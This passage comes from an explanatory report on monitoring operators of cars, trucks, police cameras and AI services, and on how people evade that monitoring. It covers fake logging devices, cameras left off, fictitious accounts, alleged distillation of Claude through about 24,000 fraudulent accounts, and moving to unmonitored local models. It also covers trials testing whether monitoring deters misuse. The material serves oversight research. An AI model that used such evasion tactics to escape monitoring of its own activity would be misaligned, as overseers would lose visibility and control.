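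In 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict, but Tesla called it irrelevant. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Bolado, 2026, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

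The hacker says Tesla has since restricted access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. It would be better if the maker had to give the driver and the police a copy of the snapshot on request, so that they did not depend on hackers. The car could also send a fingerprint of the snapshot to an independent body when it uploads the file.

### What the EU AI Act requires

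Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, a minimum that *Right to History (2026)* also cites. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

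None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The duties for those uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Systems in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

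Much operator telemetry will stay outside these duties even then. The Act leaves car safety systems almost entirely to vehicle law and excludes purely military AI. A chatbot does not become high-risk just because its provider scans conversations for abuse. The Act most clearly covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate their staff. A haulage firm that uses AI to score its drivers from cabin video would have to inform them and keep the system's logs for six months. The distraction warning system in the same cab must delete its data immediately.

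The Act is vague about what the logs must contain and sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. They need not include searches without a match or what the verifiers saw on their screens. Zhao notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Two technical standards on logging, one international and one European, were awaiting final approval in September 2026.

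### How long to keep the data

People often discover misuse and mistakes late, which is the main argument for keeping logs for a long time. The Tesla plaintiffs recovered their evidence five and a half years after the crash.

The argument for deleting logs early is that a log of warnings also records when people worked, where they drove and what they asked a chatbot. A data breach at a firm that keeps its logs for five years would expose about ten times as much data as one at a firm that keeps them for six months, and nearly all of that data concerns people who did nothing wrong.

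A short default retention period, with a freeze on deletion after an incident, avoids much of this conflict. In the Florida case the police asked for data 28 days after the crash, so a 30-day period would have been enough if the request had stopped the deletion of the right file. But the holder of the records should not be the only one who can order a freeze, because the holder could let unfavourable records expire. An airbag deployment, a ban or a referral to the police should trigger a freeze automatically, and the operator should be able to request one.

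A freeze doesn't help with slow misuse that nobody notices at the time. For such cases, a provider can keep a small part of the data longer, as Anthropic does with flagged conversations and classifier scores. It will still lose early messages that looked harmless.

A firm can delete entries from a hash chain and still verify the rest if the designers plan for it. If the firm removes the oldest entries, it can still check the remaining ones against the outside copy. Removing one person's entries from the middle would break the chain, unless the chain links fingerprints of the entries, which the firm can keep when it deletes the content.

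### A checklist for auditors

Before opening the log, the auditor should write down the claim to be checked, the period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one. Each check can end in a pass, a fail or "cannot tell". If the result is "cannot tell", the auditor should name the missing record.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the log identify the person? | Pick ten entries and ask for proof of who was using the system. Look for shared logins. |
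| Do the clocks agree? | Cause an event that two devices record, and compare the times and time zones. |
| Is the system version clear? | Pick an old entry and ask for the software and settings in use at that moment. |
| Does the log show what the operator saw and did? | Silence a warning, trigger it, and see whether the entry differs from one for a warning that sounded. |
| Would a later change show? | Get the latest fingerprint and the number of entries directly from the outside party, then recalculate the chain. |
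| Would a missing event show? | Compare the log, in both directions, with a record that its owner does not write. |
| Can others get the data? | Ask for a list of all copies, then request one as an operator or investigator would. |
| Does an incident stop deletion? | Stage one, wait until the normal deletion date has passed, and ask for the data. |
| Does deletion happen otherwise? | Search for entries older than the retention period, including in backups. |
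| Do the people recorded know? | Ask several of them what the log contains, and compare their answers with its actual fields. |

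## Recognising and limiting evasion

Some users try to keep their misuse out of the monitoring data or make it look lawful. They may satisfy a sensor without doing what it is meant to check for, stop a recording or never start one, alter the records, act under another identity, or move to a tool that nobody monitors. Each kind of evasion leaves different traces, but most of these traces can also have innocent causes.

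### Satisfying the sensor

The Tesla drivers who stopped reminders with a knee triggered the torque sensor without holding the wheel. The researchers found out only because they had also filmed the drivers. In general, a disagreement between two sensors is the best sign of this kind of evasion.

Truck drivers can do something similar with the labels in their logs. In the US, a driver may log a trip as "personal conveyance", or private use of the truck while off duty. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* cites moving a load forward under this label as an example of an old-school false log. The device records the movement correctly, but the driver mislabels work as private use. The route can reveal this, for example if the supposedly private trip ends much closer to the customer's warehouse.

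According to CDLLife's *Expect extra scrutiny on ELD tampering and load securement during Roadcheck 2026*, US inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for false duty records in 2025. The article notes that drivers can also make inaccurate entries because they misunderstand the rules, so the total is not a count of deliberate falsifications.

### Cameras that officers did not switch on

The inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) reviewed 53 cases of serious force in 2021. According to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021), 218 of the officers involved wore cameras and were required to activate them. Of these, seven never did and 41 did so late without justification, a combined 22 percent.

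The recordings also showed whether a camera had been on before the officer activated it. While it is on, a camera constantly records a two-minute loop, which it saves on activation. In 51 recordings, about a quarter, some or all of the loop was missing, in all but one case because the officer had not kept the camera on. Of these officers, 33 were in the field, where the rules required them to keep it on.

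Missing body-camera footage does not show why the camera was off. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) describes an audit that found Atlanta police officers recorded 88 percent of encounters in 2024, up from 33 percent in an audit covering 2016 to 2018. But they started recording late or stopped early about 20 percent of the time, which the auditors said could be a mistake or an attempt to hide wrongdoing. An officer's record over many encounters is more informative. Someone who forgets should miss routine encounters as often as disputed ones, so gaps that cluster around searches and complaints are more suspicious.

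If an officer neither films nor reports a stop, an auditor may have nothing to examine. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD seeks to fire 2 officers in gang unit* (2023) reports that one gang unit was investigated because a motorist complained about a search. Investigators then found many other stops in which the unit's officers had improperly switched off their cameras or failed to document the encounter. *LAPD Disbands Gang Unit Amid Bodycam Investigation* reports that LAPD officials admit most footage goes unwatched.

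The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department's Gang Enforcement Detail Stops* (2026) examined 300 reported stops from 2023. Officers failed to activate their body cameras on time in 199 of 716 required cases, or 27.8 percent. They also filed no stop report for 61 of the 541 people they detained.

The office then looked for stops that officers had not reported. It reviewed 10,469 videos and found only six incidents that officers possibly should have reported. This is weak reassurance, because the review could not find stops that nobody filmed. The 27.8 percent comes from stops that officers chose to report, so the rate for all stops could well be higher.

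### Falsified driving logs

US truck drivers may generally drive for up to 11 hours before they must take 10 hours off. Most use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records driving time. On 12 November 2026 the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), took 133 of these devices off its list of registered models (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*). It was the largest removal so far. The agency revoked 121 of them, and providers withdrew the other 12.

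FMCSA alleges that some providers let trucking companies call a support line to erase driving time and create fake rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections.

Some of the logs contained impossible speeds of up to 130 mph. A truck travelling at 65 mph takes 12 hours to cover 780 miles, which is one hour over the limit. If someone cuts the logged driving time to six hours but leaves the distance unchanged, the truck appears to have travelled at 130 mph.

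A more careful forger avoids such mistakes. Jeremy Disbrow of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets inspection standards, said that tampered devices "usually look perfect", according to Heavy Duty Trucking. He added that many providers alter the shipping papers to match. Inspectors then need a record the provider does not control, such as a fuel station's record of a sale made while the driver was supposedly asleep at home.

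Inspectors who can tell that a driver's log is false may still be unable to work out the true hours. Overdrive's *ELD tampering* explains that the rules on false entries required an inspector to prove that the driver had exceeded a limit, which is impossible when someone has rewritten entire days. A CVSA committee therefore proposed a separate violation for tampering, and inspectors used a new code for it in 2026.

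The penalty for the driver is light. According to Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*, a driver caught in Oregon with a completely fake log has to stop for 10 hours, which is as long as the rest the driver should have taken anyway.

Revoking an electronic logging device (ELD) has limited effect if the same product is also listed under other names. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that removing one of these "chameleon" devices eliminates only a small share of the devices with the same fault. Manufacturers currently certify their own devices. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent certification and better fraud detection. Independent testing would help against devices built for cheating, but a provider could still change the software after passing the test.

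### Fictitious drivers and fraudulent accounts

In December 2022 a truck travelling at 65 to 70 mph hit the back of a slow-moving bus in Virginia, killing three people. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* attributes the crash to the truck driver's fatigue after too many hours of driving. His employer, Triton Logistics, had created fictitious driver accounts in its logging system, which let drivers exceed the limit on driving hours.

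According to the trucking magazine Land Line, the driver and a supposed co-driver had the same licence number, and their logins differed only by two letters at the end. A search for duplicate licence numbers would have exposed the false identity.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly did this for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow this use of Claude.

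The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy lawful user could also reach, but TechInformed, summarising Anthropic's post, describes a consistent technical setup behind clusters of accounts. OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Both accusations come from competitors that hold the evidence, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it published its article.

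### Moving to a tool nobody monitors

A provider cannot monitor people who run an AI model on their own computer. Similarly, truck owners can lawfully avoid electronic logging by using trucks from before model year 2000, which are exempt. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) lists FMCSA's decision to keep that exemption among its recent actions. The crackdown on fraudulent devices also temporarily returns some drivers to less automatic records. According to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*, drivers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, and they use paper logs or logging software in the meantime.

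The existence of these options does not show how many people choose them to avoid monitoring. The only trace may be an account that goes quiet or a company that buys an old truck, and people do both for ordinary reasons. Someone who moves only some of their activity can leave more evidence. One Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, but OpenAI could still see part of the activity.

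### What the countermeasures collect

Measures against evasion generally apply to everyone, because the operator of the monitoring does not know in advance who will evade it.

| Countermeasure | Evasion it limits | Extra data about everyone else | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holster sensor that starts the camera | Leaving the camera off | Time and place of each draw, and more footage of bystanders | Stops in which nobody draws a gun |
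| Signal that a car's camera is blocked | Covering the camera | A stored fault in the car | Drivers who lawfully silence the warning |
| Checks across accounts | Running many accounts | Links between people who share a network, card or employer | Accounts with nothing visible in common |
| Identity verification | Inventing a user | Proof of identity tied to a person's conversations | Stolen or borrowed identities |

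A holster sensor starts the camera when an officer draws a weapon, so recording does not depend on an officer who may be busy or may have something to hide. According to Shute and Mecray, such systems can also store when and where the officer drew the weapon. If the sensor also starts the cameras of nearby officers, a single draw in a block of flats may put several families on video. The sensor would do little about undocumented searches, since an officer can search a car without drawing a gun.

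The signal for a blocked camera intrudes much less on drivers' privacy, because neither the signal nor its safeguards require keeping images of the driver. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the warning light for a lasting obstruction comes back on at every start until someone fixes the problem, and vehicle inspectors can check it. Manufacturers must also protect the light against simple tampering or provide another way to check the system.

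The rule is weaker on temporary problems. If a scarf hides too much of the driver's face for the system to work, the manufacturer need only describe that limitation in written information. This hardly matters for the EU distraction warning, because a driver who dislikes the sound can switch it off and has little reason to cover the camera. Drivers have more reason to cover it where monitoring can lead to a lasting penalty, as with Tesla's strikes.

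A provider that runs checks across accounts must compare lawful users with each other as well as with suspects. Students in one hall of residence may share a network address, and colleagues may share a payment card. These links can make people who are acting independently look coordinated.

Identity verification can require the most sensitive data. If a service with 100 million accounts demanded an identity document for each one to remove 24,000 fraudulent accounts, it would collect about 4,200 documents from lawful users for every fraudulent account. A thief who broke into the service could then learn the names of people who had asked about an illness or a divorce. If the service instead asked only 100,000 suspicious accounts for proof, and these included all 24,000 fraudulent ones, 76,000 lawful users would have to identify themselves.

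Neither version would stop someone who pays a stranger to pass the check. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys would also have appeared under verified customers' names, and stricter checks could make investigators more confident that they had the right person when they did not.

Monitors should therefore start with the data they already have. Triton's duplicate licence number, for example, was already in the system. The NTSB recommended that logging providers keep an audit log of who changed driver lists, licence numbers and logins, and when. Such a log adds some data about office staff but hardly any about drivers. The board also recommended that Triton use driver-facing cameras for coaching. These may reveal fatigue that a false log hides, but they also film careful drivers throughout their working day.

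### Who is left in view

The people who remain visible to monitoring are mostly those who follow the rules, make mistakes or don't bother to hide. During a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026, inspectors in North America took 929 drivers off the road for violating the limits on working hours and 146 for tampering with logging devices, according to Truckers News' *Roadcheck results*. Inspectors can easily catch a driver whose accurate log shows 12 hours at the wheel, but they may miss one who drove for 15 hours and has a well-made false log.

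The evaders may also be more dangerous. A CVSA study found that trucking companies cited for tampering with electronic logging devices had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than companies without such citations (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). CVSA describes this as an association. Companies that falsify logs may also neglect their brakes, so accurate logs alone might not eliminate the difference. But the comparison group probably includes some companies whose tampering nobody noticed, which could make the measured difference too small.

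A fall in detected misuse may not mean that misuse has fallen. Suppose an AI service has 1,000 misusers, of whom 800 are careless and 200 determined, and it detects 60 percent of each group, or 600 cases. The next year, 150 of the determined misusers switch to models on their own computers, and nothing else changes. The service now detects 510 cases and can report a 15 percent fall, although the same 1,000 people are still misusing AI. If a determined misuser does five times as much harm as a careless one, about 42 percent of the harm now occurs where the service cannot detect it.

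Some of the 150 would probably give up or achieve less with a weaker model, so making misuse harder has value even when it doesn't stop everyone.

Detected cases can also rise because monitoring covers more activity, even if misuse does not increase. The share of encounters that Atlanta's officers recorded was about 2.7 times as high in 2024 as in the earlier audit. If misconduct was equally common in recorded and unrecorded encounters, the share of all encounters with misconduct on video would have risen by the same factor even if officers' behaviour had not changed. A police department or AI provider that reports detected misuse should therefore also report how much activity it monitored and any signs of evasion, such as missing footage or linked fraudulent accounts.

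## Testing whether monitoring reduces misuse

Counts of detected cases can mislead, so to test whether monitoring reduces misuse, researchers have to compare monitored operators with similar unmonitored ones and measure misuse the same way in both groups. They have done this most often with police body cameras.

### The deterrence argument

According to deterrence theory, people break rules less often when they expect to be caught and punished. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, applies this to body cameras, which it calls a "credible threat" to officers who use excessive force. It also describes a second mechanism, in which people who know someone is watching tend to behave in more socially acceptable ways.

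Recording does little if hardly anyone reviews the recordings or acts on them. Suppose a police department records 88 percent of encounters, as Atlanta did in 2024, reviews one recording in 100, and disciplines officers in half the cases of misconduct it finds. An act of misconduct would lead to discipline 0.44 percent of the time. Recording every encounter would raise this only to 0.5 percent, while reviewing five recordings in 100 would raise it to 2.2 percent. In practice, the risk is higher for serious incidents because complaints prompt reviews. Officers also respond to the risk they perceive, which may be quite different from the actual risk.

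People may not be thinking about the camera. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, note that officers may forget they are wearing one. They also cite three studies in which most members of the public did not remember whether the officer had worn a camera.

Deterrence can also reduce the monitored behaviour but make something else worse. According to one economic theory, when an employer rewards or punishes one measurable part of a job, workers put less effort into the parts nobody measures. A driver whose bonus depends on avoiding hard braking may brake more gently but still read messages at the wheel. A good test therefore has to include behaviour that the system does not monitor.

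### Body cameras

*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* combines ten randomised trials covering 2.2 million officer-hours. On average, cameras had no effect on officers' use of force. The difference between the groups with and without cameras was 0.021 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.089 to 0.130), and 0.2 is commonly considered a small effect.

Assaults on officers who wore cameras increased by 0.176 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.061 to 0.290. Lum and colleagues report that the researchers suspect cameras make some officers too self-conscious to take control of a situation. Officers with video evidence might also be more willing to report an assault.

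*Contagious Accountability*, which combines seven trials with 1,847 officers, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Complaints against the police fell by 93 percent from before the trials to after, but there was no significant difference between the groups with and without cameras. A department that looked only at its own figures before and after would have concluded that the cameras were highly effective.

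The researchers' explanation is contamination, meaning the cameras also affected the control group. They had randomized by shift, so an officer could wear a camera on Monday but not on Tuesday. If the officer stayed careful on Tuesday, complaints would fall in both groups and the trial would miss a real effect.

But complaints would also fall in both groups if a department had changed its complaints procedure or had joined the trial after an unusually bad year. To distinguish these explanations from contamination, researchers would need another control group at stations where nobody wears a camera.

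Lum and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that compared officers with and without cameras. *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) later combined 18 US studies of police reforms. Only ten of those were about body cameras, so its averages also reflect training and other changes.

| Review | Outcome | Average change | 95 percent interval |
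|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | Use of force | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Lum and colleagues | Complaints | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Lum and colleagues | Assaults on officers and resistance | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
| Jefferys and colleagues | Use of force | −11% | −25% to +5% |
| Jefferys and colleagues | Complaints | −18% | −39% to +12% |

In the 2020 review, only the fall in complaints is statistically significant, and its cause is unclear. Officers may have treated people better, or people may have been less willing to file complaints that video could contradict. CrimeSolutions rates cameras "Ineffective" at reducing the use of force. That rating is a little too strong, because the interval includes a fall of almost a fifth and contamination may have hidden part of any effect. The July 2026 version of the UK College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* still relies largely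 on the same review.

Cameras may work better when officers have less choice about using them. Lum and colleagues found signs that use of force fell more in agencies that tightly restricted that choice. This fits deterrence theory, because officers who can leave their cameras off, as many in Los Angeles did, have less to fear from them. But agencies with strict rules may also have supervised their officers better in other ways.

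Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020), in *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, studied 436 officers in Phoenix. Assigning an officer a camera made no difference to arrests or complaints. When officers switched the camera on, complaints were less common, but arrests and use of force were more common. Cameras may not have caused the extra force, since officers who expect trouble have more reason to start recording. Huff and colleagues used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of recording from officers' reasons for choosing to record, but it works only if being given a camera changes nothing except whether the officer records.

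Jefferys and colleagues found the clearest reductions in two randomised camera trials with officers who had volunteered. Force and complaints together fell by an average of 31 percent in those trials, compared with a non-significant 8 percent in studies where participation was mandatory. Two trials are too few to establish that volunteering matters, and the difference between 31 and 8 percent was not itself statistically significant. If the difference is real, cameras may be less effective at controlling a department's worst officers, who are unlikely to volunteer.

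### Reporting a pointed gun

Some police departments require officers to file a report when they point a gun at someone, even if they don't fire. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Jay Jennings and Meghan Rubado describe their study of 5,141 fatal police shootings by more than 1,100 US departments between 2000 and 2015. Of the policies they examined, only this one was associated with a significant difference in death rates, which were lower in departments that had it. They estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest rates had required such reports. They found no link between the rule and the number of officers killed.

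Jennings and Rubado acknowledge that they did not show that the rule causes fewer deaths. Departments that adopt it may also train officers better or hire more carefully. In addition, their information on policies came from a 2013 survey. The police in Norwich, Connecticut, added the rule around 2009, so a comparison based on that survey would credit the rule with any low death rate there from 2000 onwards, including the years before the rule existed.

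Following one department over time avoids comparing different cities. *Use of force policies associated with less police violence*, a page by Wesley Jennings on the site of the advocacy group Campaign Zero, reports a "gradual, permanent reduction" in police shootings in Dallas after it adopted the rule. Other changes in Dallas during those years could have contributed.

Jay Jennings and Rubado suggest two ways the rule could work. Officers may take it as a sign that the department is serious about avoiding force, or the prospect of paperwork may make them hesitate. A holster sensor would count draws more reliably than officers do, but replacing the report with a sensor could remove the deterrent if the paperwork is what makes officers hesitate.

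Evidence from policing doesn't show which part of such a policy matters. Grits for Breakfast's *why txlege should add point and report* (2021) says that from the 1970s US police departments limited when officers could shoot, began requiring a report of every shot, and in some cases set up boards to review shootings. Police shootings fell significantly, but because these changes came together, we can't credit the fall to the reports alone.

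### The truck logging mandate

On 18 December 2017 the US began requiring electronic logging devices in nearly all large trucks. The government had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether it did. According to a University of Arkansas summary, the researchers used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their control group was eight large trucking companies that had installed the devices years earlier. A change in the weather or the economy that affected everyone should appear in both groups, so the researchers measured how much more the smaller companies changed than the large ones.

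After the mandate, companies with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of working-hour limits but 26 percent more for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes among small companies did not fall relative to those among large ones, and may have risen.

Scott and colleagues interpret this as displacement. Many truckers earn more when they drive more miles. A trucker who used to drive 12 hours at 65 mph and hide the last hour in a paper log would have to average about 71 mph to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours. According to the University of Arkansas summary, fatal truck crashes are much more strongly linked to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so even a modest increase in speeding could cancel the benefit of more rest.

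An earlier version of the study gave different figures. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reported that hours violations fell by 36.7 percent at first and by "a further 51.7%" once strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. The second figure is probably the total fall, because in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) the researchers themselves described falls of roughly 36 percent and then more than 50 percent. If it were a further fall, the total would be 69 percent.

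The two stages are useful evidence about deterrence. The devices recorded the same things before and after April 2018, but compliance improved further when the penalties became stricter. Deterrence theory predicts this improvement when consequences become more likely, though some of it may have come from companies that installed the devices late.

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the increase in speeding. He told the trucking magazine CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He credited tracking systems, often bought with the logging devices, that show managers how fast their trucks are going.

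Both findings could be correct. If speeding violations fell by 30 percent at the large companies and by 12 percent at the small ones, speeding would be down across the industry, but the small companies' violations would have risen 26 percent relative to the large companies'. In that case the mandate might not have made anyone drive faster, and the large companies might have improved more for other reasons.

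Bryan's comparison is the weaker of the two because he gave no figures and had no control group. He also compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, so the first period included a whole winter and the first three months of the mandate. Scott and colleagues have better evidence that small companies did worse than large ones on unsafe driving, but the cause is less certain. Their result on crashes matters most because the rule was meant to reduce crashes.

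### Warnings with and without coaching

Trials in company vehicles can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of a person following up on it. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and elsewhere, is the most informative. It covered 315 vehicles at 20 sites of a delivery company and an oil and gas services company for about two years.

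Every vehicle had cameras that faced the driver and the road. At the control sites, drivers got no individual feedback. At the other sites, a light in the cab flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. During one part of the study, supervisors there also showed drivers videos of their risky driving and discussed how to improve.

The odds that a video showed seriously risky driving were 48 percent lower with coaching and lights than in the control group, after allowing for the groups' different starting points. The interval ran from 18 to 67 percent lower. With lights alone, the odds were 14 percent lower, but the interval ran from 49 percent lower to 43 percent higher, so the lights may have helped a lot, done nothing or made things worse. Coaching with lights worked significantly better than lights alone.

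The trial's cameras saved a video when a sensor registered a sudden movement such as hard braking. Drivers can learn to drive more smoothly and avoid triggering the camera while still using a phone. The vendor therefore normally adjusts the sensitivity over time, which keeps videos coming but makes it harder to compare one month with another. For the study, the researchers had the vendor keep a separate sensitivity setting fixed throughout and randomly select one video per vehicle per day.

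The study still has limitations. The researchers randomly assigned the oil and gas company's 13 sites but not the delivery company's seven. They also excluded the sampled videos with a blocked view, about 16 percent of the total. If coaching led drivers to cover the camera more often, excluding those videos would make coaching look more effective than it was. The study also used the monitoring system itself to measure the outcome, and it did not measure whether crashes fell.

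A recent trial with teenagers, *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern. It randomly assigned Ohio drivers aged 16 or 17 who had recently received a traffic citation to three groups, and analysed 80 from each. All had a recording device in the car. One group got no feedback, and the other two got alerts and regular reports. In one of those two, the parents also saw the reports and learned how to discuss them without lecturing.

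Feedback alone barely changed the rate of risky events such as hard braking, which was 2 percent lower than in the control group. With the parents involved, the rate was 32 percent lower. Feedback also reduced the share of miles that teenagers drove while speeding, by 36 percent without the parents and 46 percent with them. Feedback alone can therefore change some behaviour. Because the parents got both the training and the reports, the trial cannot show which of these mattered.

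The control groups in both trials had the same equipment, so the trials tested what people did with the recordings rather than the effect of recording itself. Both suggest that feedback works better when another person follows it up. That fits the Autopilot study, in which drivers learned the timing of automatic reminders that no one else saw.

To measure the effect of being watched, researchers need a period in which drivers don't know about the monitoring. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes such a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. A vendor secretly installed monitoring devices in the pickups of oil and gas workers. After the employer revealed the monitoring and began coaching, speeding fell by 60 percent and aggressive driving by 50 percent. Because both changes came together, researchers can't separate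 their effects. Recording drivers covertly also raises obvious objections.

The same institute tracked seven truck fleets before, during and after a trial of monitoring and coaching. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, serious safety events fell by 64 percent in one fleet and 37 percent in another during the trial. In the two months after the institute withdrew the system, the reductions were 73 and 69 percent. Drivers may have kept their new habits, but the second fleet's much larger reduction after the withdrawal suggests that something else, such as the season or the routes, also affected the results.

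Newer dashcams use AI to detect phone use and other distractions, and their reported results are much better. Truck News' *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams* describes an analysis by Samsara, which sells them. Fleets that combined cameras facing both ways with alerts and coaching had 73 percent fewer crashes over 30 months. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports that the analysis covered 2,600 fleets.

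Samsara's figure measures crashes, which are the right outcome, across a large number of fleets, but the companies chose to buy the cameras. A company is more likely to buy them just after several bad crashes, when its crash rate would probably fall somewhat anyway. It may also replace dangerous drivers or old trucks at the same time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much the cameras themselves reduce crashes. A trial that randomly chose which depots got the cameras first would be much more convincing.

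### No controlled test for AI model services

There appears to be no published controlled test of whether monitoring the users of an AI service reduces misuse. Providers' ban counts show how much enforcement takes place, but not how much misuse there would be without it.

Researchers test how well monitors detect misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) evaluates monitors on simulated records of AI agents carrying out harmful requests. No people took part, so the study could not measure whether monitoring would change anyone's behavior.

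One of its findings shows why good detection may not reduce harm. The monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful requests the model was about to refuse anyway, so the flags prevented no further harm from those requests. Flags could still help if they led the provider to users who were trying other ways to get the same answers, but they would also send human reviewers many cases that ended harmlessly.

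Providers are well placed to run a trial, since they control when each customer gets a new feature. They could not ethically leave a control group without any monitoring, particularly for child sexual abuse material, but they could test an addition to their existing monitoring.

#### How a trial could work

Suppose a provider supplies its model to 60 dating apps, whose members use it to help write messages. The provider wants to know whether a new check for romance fraud reduces it. Each month for six months, it turns on the check at ten more apps, chosen at random. In the third month, 30 apps have the check and 30 do not, and both groups are subject to the same seasonal changes and fraud trends. By the end, every app has the check.

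The trial should measure an outcome that the new check doesn't produce, such as the number of fraud reports from people who received the messages. Recipients can report a fraudster even if the provider has noticed nothing or the fraudster has switched to another model. The apps would have to keep their reporting button and their definition of fraud unchanged throughout the trial. The number of banned accounts would be useless as a measure, because the check would raise it even if fraud stayed the same.

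The *FEEDBACK trial*, a planned study of whether feedback and financial incentives make young drivers safer, uses the same principle. Its main outcome is crashes reported to the police, which the researchers will look up with the drivers' licence numbers. The drivers' safety scores from the monitoring are a secondary outcome.

The provider would also have to watch for displacement. If fraudsters moved from apps with the check to apps still waiting for it, fraud would rise in the comparison group and the check would look more effective than it was. To help detect this, the provider could track reports at a few similar apps outside the trial and count other kinds of abuse on the apps in the trial.

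The check could reduce fraud by removing fraudsters or by deterring them. To separate these effects, the provider could turn on the check in every app and randomly choose which apps tell their members about it. Any difference in fraud between the two groups would then come from the notice. This design also leaves nobody unprotected, but it can show only whether the notice deters people, not whether the check works.

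#### How many observations it needs

Serious misuse is rare, so a trial needs a lot of data. Let *p₁* be the share of shifts with an incident without monitoring, and *p₂* the share with it. The number of shifts needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is based on the conventional 5 percent risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and 80 percent chance (the trial's power) of detecting one that does. If officers use force in two of every 1,000 shifts, the formula gives these numbers.

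| True fall in incidents | Shifts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23,500 |
| 20% | 176,000 |
| 10% | 744,000 |

A department with 500 officers who each work 200 shifts a year would need three and a half years to detect a 20 percent fall. The ten body-camera trials covered about 220,000 ten-hour shifts in both groups combined. If force was as rare in those trials as in this example, even their combined sample was too small to detect a 20 percent fall reliably.

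The formula assumes that each shift is independent, so it underestimates the sample a trial needs. One aggressive officer may account for several incidents, and members of the same dating app tend to attract the same fraudsters. If each app has 6,000 members and fraud affects two in 1,000, the formula gives about 30 apps per group. But if members of the same app are even slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.001, the trial needs about seven times as many, or 205 per group. The numbers would differ for a staggered trial, but adding apps would still help far more than adding members to the same apps.

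No provider has enough users to test whether monitoring reduces the rarest harms. In the earlier example of users planning serious violence, about one user in two million would carry out an attack. A trial would need about 700 million users in each group to detect a 20 percent fall in attacks. A provider can run a trial on fraud or spam, but for attacks it has to rely on what the police learn from individual referrals.

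## Measuring the effect on lawful users

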